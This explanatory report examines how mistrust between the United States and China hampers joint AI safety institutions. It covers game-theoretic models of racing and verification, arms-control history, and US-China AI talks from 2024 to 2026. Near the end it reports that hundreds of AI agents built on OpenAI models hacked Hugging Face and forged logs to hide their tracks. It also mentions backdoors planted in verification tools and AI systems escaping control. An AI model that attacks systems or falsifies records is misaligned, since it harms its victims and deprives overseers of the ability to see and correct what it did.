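# Mistrust between the United States and China as an obstacle to joint AI safety institutions

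## What a joint AI safety institution is and how mistrust affects it

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world. American companies lead at the frontier, with the most advanced chips and a fast-growing number of data centres. Chinese companies, which cannot legally buy the best of those chips, have instead pursued wide adoption with cheaper models that anyone may download and adapt. ABC News gave this account in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington.

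Some dangers of such systems would cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names two, easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over the systems. If a poorly secured system in one country helps terrorists obtain a weapon, the other country's caution does little to protect it. This is why there is interest in joint AI safety institutions, which are standing arrangements in which both governments take part to reduce dangers from AI.

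Mistrust here means the belief that the other side is likely to break an agreement or use it to gain an advantage. Mistrust between the two governments is high. Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, ABC News reported, and Beijing accuses Washington of holding back Chinese companies to build a monopoly.

### Five kinds of institution

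Joint AI safety institutions differ mainly in how much each side has to reveal to the other. An incident channel, which one government uses to warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack, requires the least because each side chooses what to send. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). To join, a government only has to believe that someone with authority will answer and that a warning is more likely to be genuine than a trick.

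A regular dialogue brings officials together on a schedule. The same summit produced one, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Each government must believe that the other's officials speak for its decision-makers and have not come merely to stall or to find out what their rival knows and fears.

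With shared testing standards, the two sides agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, or on what counts as an incident, and then each tests its own systems at home. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call this coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, and reserve "collaboration" for joint work. They rate common protocols among the safer forms of cooperation between rivals, since writing down what everyone already knows reveals little. Each side must still trust the other to apply the standard honestly when nobody is watching, and not to shape the wording to favor its own companies, as states and firms have often tried to do in other standard-setting bodies.

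Joint research goes further, because scientists from the two countries share methods and perhaps equipment. How much further depends on the topic. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on research into ways to check claims about AI systems than on shared computing infrastructure or joint evaluations. Developing a method for attesting how much computing a training run used probably wouldn't help anyone build a stronger model, whereas evaluating whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons involves state secrets from the start. But even in research on checking claims, a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and use it later to fake compliance. Each party must therefore believe that the project will not make its partner more dangerous and that its partner is not secretly sabotaging the work.

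An inspectorate is the most intrusive kind of joint institution. Its staff would have the right to enter facilities, including data centres, and to examine records. A government that admits inspectors must trust them to report their findings truthfully and keep everything else they see confidential. It must also believe that if they report no violations by its rival, there are none.

The joint institutions that require little trust do not limit AI development. Even with an excellent incident channel, each government can still build whatever it likes. A binding limit would probably need something close to an inspectorate, so mistrust is the greatest obstacle to the institution that could do the most for safety.

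### Three sources of mistrust

People who say that Washington and Beijing "don't trust each other" may mean any of three things. One is that each side doubts the other's motives. The rival may want an agreement only as cover, or may want it sincerely today but not in five years. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, so even a state that is content now may become dissatisfied later.

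Doubt about compliance can remain even when a rival prefers mutual restraint to a race, because the rival may still cheat if it expects to get away with it or suspects that everyone else is cheating.

A state may also fear that cooperation will help its rival even if the rival fully honours the agreement. Bucknall and colleagues list four versions of this fear for AI safety research. Joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the side that is behind catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a hostile partner an opening to do damage. Jervis generally thought that a state gains by making cooperation more rewarding for the other side, but he added in a footnote that this holds only if the rewards do not leave the other side better able to threaten it later. This fear is reasonable, because states do use arms control to get ahead. In *The Purposes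 of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) counts advantage among its three main purposes, alongside disarmament and stability, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

It matters which of these kinds of mistrust a government has in mind, because inspection, the standard remedy, directly addresses only one of them. Inspection can settle whether a rival is complying, but it can reveal little about what the rival will want in ten years. It can also worsen the fear of helping the rival, because inspectors may learn things the rival can use.

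### The security dilemma

Mistrust can grow even when neither state has bad motives, through what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In the early twentieth century, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping. German leaders could see that the same navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended.

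The exchange over AI in September 2026 followed the same pattern. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development on safety grounds. He wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, and also that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. An American reader may see the restrictions as a safety margin, but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reported.

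Jervis thought that failures of empathy cause much of the damage. A government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will treat a rival's objections as proof of guilt, because it assumes that only an aggressor could object. Sometimes planners overlook the cooperative option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covers what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, but never mentions the possibility that neither would.

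The idea is harmful when people apply it too freely. Jervis also points out that British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as an ordinary statesman with limited grievances. Some rivals really are hostile, and the security dilemma doesn't help identify which ones.

### How much confidence restraint needs

This example shows how mistrust leads to a race and how detection can counter it. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race. The numbers are one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

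| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this pattern a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who will all eat well if everyone stays at his post but will lose the stag if one leaves to chase a rabbit. Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint has an expected value of 3p, and racing has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if p is at least 1/2. A state can prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race because it sees only a 40 percent chance that its rival will restrain.

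Now give the state a way of noticing. If the rival races, the state finds out in time with probability 0.8, starts racing too, and gets 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 3p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 2.2p. Racing is still worth 1 + p, on the assumption that the state's own racing goes undetected. The two are equal at p = 1/6. So a state that thinks its rival will probably cheat can still rationally hold back, provided that it will probably catch the cheating early. (If the rival can detect equally well, racing alone brings only 1.2 on average, and the chance needed drops to 1/10.)

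The 0.8 in this sum combines monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is the gathering of evidence, by satellites, spies, sensors, inspectors or compulsory reports. Verification also requires someone to judge whether that evidence amounts to a violation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues from the history of nuclear test bans that how much remaining doubt is acceptable is a political decision. Opponents of a deal can always ask for a little more certainty. Enforcement is how the other party responds to a violation, whether by imposing penalties or by dropping its own restraint. The words "in time" matter because proof that arrives after the rival has won is worth 0.

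If a lead in AI now means dominance, so that racing alone brings 4 instead of 2, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation is much harder. Against a rival certain to restrain, racing brings 4 and restraint 3. Against a rival that races, racing brings 1 and restraint less than 1. Racing is therefore the better choice at every value of p. The state's own ability to catch its rival racing doesn't change this, because the state is now tempted to race as well as afraid that its rival will.

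Fear of detection can deter a side from racing. Suppose the rival detects racing with probability d and responds, leaving both sides with 1. Racing alone is then worth d + 4(1 − d), or 4 − 3d, which falls to 3, the value of mutual restraint, when d is 1/3. One-third is the minimum because it assumes that the rival will show restraint. If the rival is equally likely to race or show restraint, and both sides are equally able to detect racing, d has to reach 1/2.

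People disagree about which payoffs fit AI. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", which implies that he believes in the payoff of 4. Daley considers a milder bargain, in which the two countries only warn each other of large training runs, and thinks even that is plausible mainly where neither side expects a small lead to last. A leader that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to sign. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a fuller game of this kind and finds that a voluntary pause is possible as long as each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of enough monitoring to make secret progress unattractive. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome in that game too, because each side does best to race if it expects the other to race.

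### The transparency–security trade-off

On these numbers, the remedy seems easy to achieve, since it requires only a one-in-three chance of detection. A state can always raise its rival's chances of detecting violations by giving it more access, which leaves the question of why rivals so seldom do this.

The best-known answer comes from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), who propose in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states resist inspections because inspectors would also see other things of value. They reject the usual explanation, that states arm because they fear secret cheating. Arming is not inherently hard to observe, they argue, because a state with nothing to hide can let the other side in. With enough monitoring there is "no need for trust", so states must have some other reason for refusing to open up.

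Their model has two states, one that may arm and one that watches. Secret arming costs the first state k, and in any one period it succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher notices the attempt with probability τ. A deal creates a surplus S, which is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watcher can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. New weapons would bring the arming state a gain G over what it would get under punishment, and δ, a number below 1, discounts payoffs that come a period later. The state stays honest if

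δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheating party stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The party also loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, because success reveals the cheating. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Better monitoring raises the left side, so the inequality sets a minimum τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet that minimum on their own, the parties can make a "closed" deal, with no access to each other's territory. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, with inspectors or other cooperation.

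If openness had no side effects, a deal with full monitoring would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Cheating would gain a side nothing it could not have had without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles can also learn how to attack it. Above some level of openness, τ, the monitoring side does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. This upper limit is called the security requirement. A deal is possible only if the minimum openness needed to ensure compliance is no higher than τ, and for many weapons it is higher. Goodwill between negotiators does not remove this conflict between ensuring compliance and protecting security.

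Coe and Vaynman test this on three historical periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build openly, and the British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". Aircraft and soldiers were harder to monitor because factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused because its military stocks had run dangerously low. Ministers worried that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

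Iraq after the Gulf War is the most troubling of the cases. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, nearly always at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. At the time, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. This should worry anyone designing rules for AI. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. The presumption deters stalling, but in Iraq a similar inference contributed to a war over weapons that did not exist.

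Coe and Vaynman compare matched pairs of Cold War negotiations. A proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could be used to monitor compliance. Talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled while the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere", which American officials eventually decided they could not accept on their own soil either. The talks succeeded in 1987 with narrower inspections. These pairs are the strongest part of the evidence because the two governments and the type of weapon stay roughly constant while the severity of the trade-off changes. However, the Soviet leadership was also changing at the time.

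According to the article, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure covers all spending on those arms races, not just the part the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off explains a "substantial portion" of failures. Because they chose the cases for variety, the cases can't show how common the trade-off is.

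The model also assumes that monitoring costs no money and never raises a false alarm. Only one side arms, although Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can. Most important for the United States and China, the model leaves out doubt about motives, because each state knows exactly what the other wants. It also leaves out domestic politics, which an earlier generation of scholars thought was the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal only because the trade-off rules out monitoring good enough to satisfy them. That seems hasty, since hawks also choose what satisfies them. Finally, the model doesn't explain why adversaries negotiate at all, which Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats as the question to settle first.

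How severe the trade-off is for AI depends on the technology and on the states. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy. Data centres are easy to see because they are large and use a lot of power, but their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and AI computing is deeply built into the economy. The same chips may serve a shopping assistant and an intelligence agency, and Daley warns that an inspector could learn which of them the chips are serving. Coe and Vaynman expect closed societies to lose more from inspection than open ones, because more of what inspectors see there is secret. By that reasoning, China would lose more than the United States from identical inspection rights. But the leading American companies keep the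 designs of their best models secret, and those designs may be the most valuable secrets in the field.

Coe and Vaynman suggest replacing visits with better sensors, or having a third party inspect and report only whether a state complied. The second option works only if both sides believe that the third party is neutral and that the rival's spies have not infiltrated it. Spies did infiltrate the inspection body in Iraq.

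Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states, and argues that uncertainty about a rival's motives can help produce them. A state that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign. If political upheaval in the rival state makes the first state less sure, an agreement with strong monitoring becomes worth the risk. The Stag Hunt numbers above illustrate this. Suppose a state raises its estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint from 5 percent to 30 percent. It still thinks cheating is more likely, and without monitoring it should keep racing, because the threshold for cooperating is 50 percent. With an 80 percent chance of detecting cheating in time, the threshold falls to about 17 percent, so it should sign.

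## Official talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have twice opened official talks on AI, but neither attempt has limited what AI systems the two countries may build. The first, under President Joe Biden, led to one meeting in Geneva and a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons. The second began when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By the end of November, it had led to a dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel and, according to the United States, an understanding about military decisions.

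### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments to deal only with AI. The United States sent Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's delegation came from the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, although the ministry also has a department for arms control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither side put arms control specialists in charge.

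Beijing's choice of department fits its apparent aim. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks much like earlier climate dialogues, as a technical discussion that would also help steady the whole relationship. The science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry attended in support. The Americans had come to discuss national security and AI governance.

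MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe mismatched delegations at the talks, with American technical experts facing Chinese political officials and the conversation drifting towards politics and trade. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) gives a similar account and quotes Center, who complained that China's "heavily 'scripted'" diplomacy does not suit such a new and fluid subject. Americans who took part in the talks say they could not be sure that their Chinese counterparts had authority to do more than read out prepared points.

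This is mostly the American account. Beijing has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI at all, and it suspects that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving America's lead. A strictly technical agenda looks one-sided to Beijing, because it covers the dangers of Chinese models and leaves out the American policy that China minds most.

The sources also disagree about the Americans' expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander call them technical experts, while Asia Society says that generalists staffed the channel and that the Geneva talks were "sorely lacking" in technical expertise. Both descriptions are probably partly right. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, but neither came from an agency that tests models.

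No second round followed the Geneva talks. Asia Society says the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, primarily because it lacked institutions with technical capacity behind it. This can't be the full explanation, because the Biden administration didn't hold another round in its remaining eight months in office either.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and declared that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

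The agreement was possible because it required little of either government. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government already thought it unwise to let software launch a nuclear weapon, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. In terms of the games in the previous section, restraint was each side's best choice whatever the other did, so neither had to estimate the chance that its rival would cheat.

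The statement would matter more if that changed. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to automate its response, and its rival would then want to know whether it had done so. The rival would have no way to find out, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect the software that recommends a launch. The transparency–security trade-off is about as severe here as it can get, since an inspector who wanted to confirm human control would have to trace how an order travels from the leader to the missile, and an attacker could use the same information to interrupt the order.

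Even full access might not settle the matter, because the sentence in the Lima statement does not define control. A system that gave a president four minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation would comply with it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines inside those systems and to bring in Britain, France and Russia, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. Such red lines would be much more specific than the Lima statement, but just as hard to verify.

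### The Beijing summit and a summer of delays

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations so that they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. China therefore faced a capability that it could not examine. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that Washington, in turn, worried about the prospect of a Chinese model equally good at cyberattacks.

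Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May and agreed to restart talks on AI, but their governments described the agreement differently from the start. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, and spoke of better governance and the "common welfare of the international community", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and said talks could start in four to eight weeks. Asia Society thought it telling that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit while Washington had published no matching statement.

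American specialists disagreed about what the talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, hoped for a way to manage crises, with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both were asking too much. They proposed that experts from the two governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, with neither side making its actions conditional on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this working in "parallel".

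Exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports can't help a government that would slow down AI development only if its rival did. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured such an exchange, but warned that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

The two sides did not meet within Bessent's four to eight weeks. In July they expected to talk in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 4 September, Chen's sources told her that the talks would be in the middle of that month, but a Treasury spokesperson told her that the two sides "may meet in October". The sources did not know whether China's side would be led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs its trade talks, or the more senior Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy.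 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue between experts, was carrying American proposals to Chinese counterparts.

One of those proposals was to ask the AI companies of both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Americans also wanted to raise distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans how important the talks were and regarded them as a major result for the leaders' summit. On safety, they complained that Washington might not be regulating the most advanced American models enough.

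American officials had hoped for something more substantial before Xi's visit, a joint working group of people with technical expertise and authority to negotiate, but they didn't get it. On 8 September American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns, which China denied, and on 12 September Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with one for tighter limits on China. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* quotes Jiang Tianjiao, an AI specialist at Fudan University, as saying that a working group was unlikely and that progress might need "some accident or crisis".

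Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more hopeful. He told Fortune on 12 September that Trump and Xi should both get the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI. He thought a deal would not be difficult to reach because it would be "like a one-page document". Such a document can be short, since the Lima statement is one sentence long and what the leaders agreed two weeks later would fit on a page. A promise to keep AI under human control needs no definitions if nobody intends to check it, but a promise not to train models above some level of ability would need the parts that mistrust affects: a measure of ability, a way to find secret training and an agreed response to violations.

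### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September, with AI on the agenda alongside trade and other matters. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and might reconvene in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

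China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' "first" dialogue on AI, although the foreign ministry had already described the Geneva talks that way. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's spokesman placed the conversation within the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Both descriptions could therefore be true, since this was the first AI dialogue held as part of those consultations. The wording shows that the Chinese officials who negotiate tariffs now handle the subject.

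Trump and Xi seemed to disagree about AI when they met at the White House on 24 September. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi stood next to him and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump's public stance and his Treasury secretary's diplomacy weren't fully consistent. Two days after the meeting, each government published an account of what they had agreed.

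The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its wording on AI appears in Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and in Berkowitz. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin of a few sentences.

| | American text | Chinese text |
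|---|---|---|
| The technology | "super intelligence", or "SI", a name both leaders had agreed to use | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two countries "agreed to establish" it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
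| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The two texts state the purpose in nearly identical words, which suggests that officials negotiated that phrase. But the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", and Xinhua's bulletin neither uses the term nor mentions such an agreement. Three days later, the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) still used "AI" in reporting a Chinese spokesperson's remarks, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi still said "AI" in October. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang also said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", which is close to what the White House had just ruled out.

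If "SI" is just Trump's new word for AI, the term doesn't affect what the channel covers. If it comes to mean only the most advanced systems, the American version of the channel would be narrower than the Chinese one. For example, if criminals used an old, freely downloadable model to shut down a port, that would clearly be an AI-related incident, but it might not be an SI incident.

Bessent has described the channel in two ways. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, a definition based on the damage. By November he was saying that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, a definition based on the model's origin. The first description seems to cover an attack on an American bank by hackers in a third country using a Chinese model that anyone can download. Under the second, China would have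 to report that attack, even though it no longer controlled the model and might not know what had happened.

### Shenzhen, and what is still missing

On 10 November, a week before travelling to China, Bessent said in New York that the coming summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported the same speech to Chinese readers as an American hope of building a channel with China, which had still not been built more than six weeks after the White House summit.

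Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions. He stated the rule in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

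The broader reading would cover a drone that picks its own target and a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than a person can react. The narrower one would cover perhaps the decision to launch an invasion or a large missile strike, which no government is likely to delegate to software. Under the narrower reading, the understanding resembles the Lima statement, because each side promises what it would do anyway. The broader reading would restrict weapons that armed forces want, so each side would have a reason to cheat and no way to catch the other. The understanding is known from a television interview, which isn't enough to establish which reading the leaders had in mind.

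The broad reading also fits poorly with the rest of the interview. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he called for American companies to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Officials may have met on the sidelines of the Shenzhen summit, or the leaders' own conversation may have replaced a meeting of experts. The reported account of Bessent's interview mentions no such meeting. A dialogue held only when the presidents meet would be a weak institution, because it would stop whenever they fell out.

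EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after receiving a warning. Both governments may have worked out some of this in private. But one purpose of such a channel is to make companies and agencies report quickly to its operator, and they can't do that if they don't know who the operator is.

A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. In a report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters expected them to discuss the tariff truce and cuts in import duties, but mentioned no plans to discuss AI.

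### Whether anyone will answer

The American and Chinese presidents had been connected by a direct telephone link for about a year when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. Washington said the bombing was an accident. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton until a week after the bombing.

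In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on a Chinese airfield. American diplomats spent hours trying to find someone in authority who would talk to them, and China held the crew for 11 days.

In early 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian weather craft blown off course, but the United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down on 4 February. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China declined, although the two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008.

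Equipment was not the problem in any of these cases, since the line existed in 1999 and 2023 and the American embassy in Beijing had ordinary telephones in 2001. In 1999 the United States was calling to say that it had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, which is the kind of message the AI channel is for. Beijing, as the injured party, may have seen no advantage in listening to an explanation before deciding how to respond.

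The balloon is the closest parallel to a runaway AI system. A device from one country crossed into another, its owner said it had gone astray, and the other government did not believe it. A warning through an official channel might have helped before the balloon arrived, but once the public had seen it, the same explanation sounded like an excuse. AI agents move faster than balloons, so there may be less time to give a believable warning.

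China has also used communication as leverage, and cut off several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), their resumption was among the results that the White House valued most from the November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create the AI channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Either government could suspend the AI channel as easily as China cut off the military dialogues.

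Sun Chenghao thinks the AI channel can work despite all this. He told Lim and Kok that it does not require the two sides "to first establish strategic mutual trust", because it rests on the recognition that both are vulnerable. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side work out what had happened and what the other intended. His colleague Xiao Qian gives the example of a malfunction in one country's AI system that the other takes for a deliberate attack.

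A small calculation supports him. Suppose the United States finds an AI agent from China inside a power company's network and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose it also believes that China would report 60 percent of real accidents and would falsely report 20 percent of attacks as accidents. If a warning arrives, the probability of an accident rises from 50 to 75 percent. That may be enough to delay retaliation while engineers investigate. For the warning to be useful, the United States needs only to believe that China is more likely to send one after an accident than after an attack. It can believe this without trusting China in general, and in this example it expects China to lie about one attack in five.

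The channel could also do harm. With the same numbers, the probability of an accident falls to 33 percent if no warning arrives, because the United States expected to hear about most accidents. But the company responsible may not have noticed what its agent was doing, or may not have told its government. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to cover their tracks. OpenAI and outside researchers described this only in late August. If the victim had been a Chinese state bank, American officials might have had nothing to report for weeks, and Beijing might have wrongly concluded that the attack was deliberate.

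Lim and Kok note that the plan leaves out the private sector, which seems a more serious defect than any lack of goodwill. Companies run most of the AI systems that might escape, whereas governments owned the missiles that might have gone off by accident during the Cold War. Governments can pass on only what companies tell them, so a channel between governments depends on domestic reporting rules.

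Other sceptics focus on how governments would use the channel. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that it is an easily achievable confidence-building measure but doubts that the two sides will use it well, and expects it to do little to reduce competition. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche thinks one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack unless both share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, welcomed the New York meeting but said that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built".

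Sun and Chen can both be right. A warning can be useful between governments that distrust each other, as the calculation shows, but the subjects Chen had in mind, such as military uses of AI and distillation, would require more trust. The record of the older telephone lines is harder for Sun to answer. The two nuclear powers also shared a vulnerability in 1999, 2001 and 2023 and had strong reason to avoid a misunderstanding, yet Chinese officials did not answer the telephone. Sun's named contacts would help only if they were allowed to answer before the leadership had settled on a position.

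### Weak bureaucracies as a rival explanation

Officials may fail to answer because they lack the authority to speak. Asia Society offers a more general version of this explanation, accepting that mistrust is fundamental but arguing that talks stall, even when both leaders want them, because bureaucracies are weak. In each country, power lies with people who cannot judge advanced models rather than with those who know how to test them. A summit between leaders who lack the right institutions therefore produces "a channel rather than a process".

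On the American side, the best testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body within the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others voluntarily let it examine their models, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run secret tests of models for nuclear risks since 2024. Bessent leads the talks with China because he led the trade negotiations, and the Treasury Department has only a small AI staff.

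A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, lasting up to 30 days and focused on cyberattacks. The benchmark that determines which models qualify is secret because publishing it could reveal what American cyber forces can do. This secrecy points to a problem for the incident channel, since the United States would have to tell China which kinds of AI behaviour it considers serious enough for a warning, a judgement similar to the one it has just made secret.

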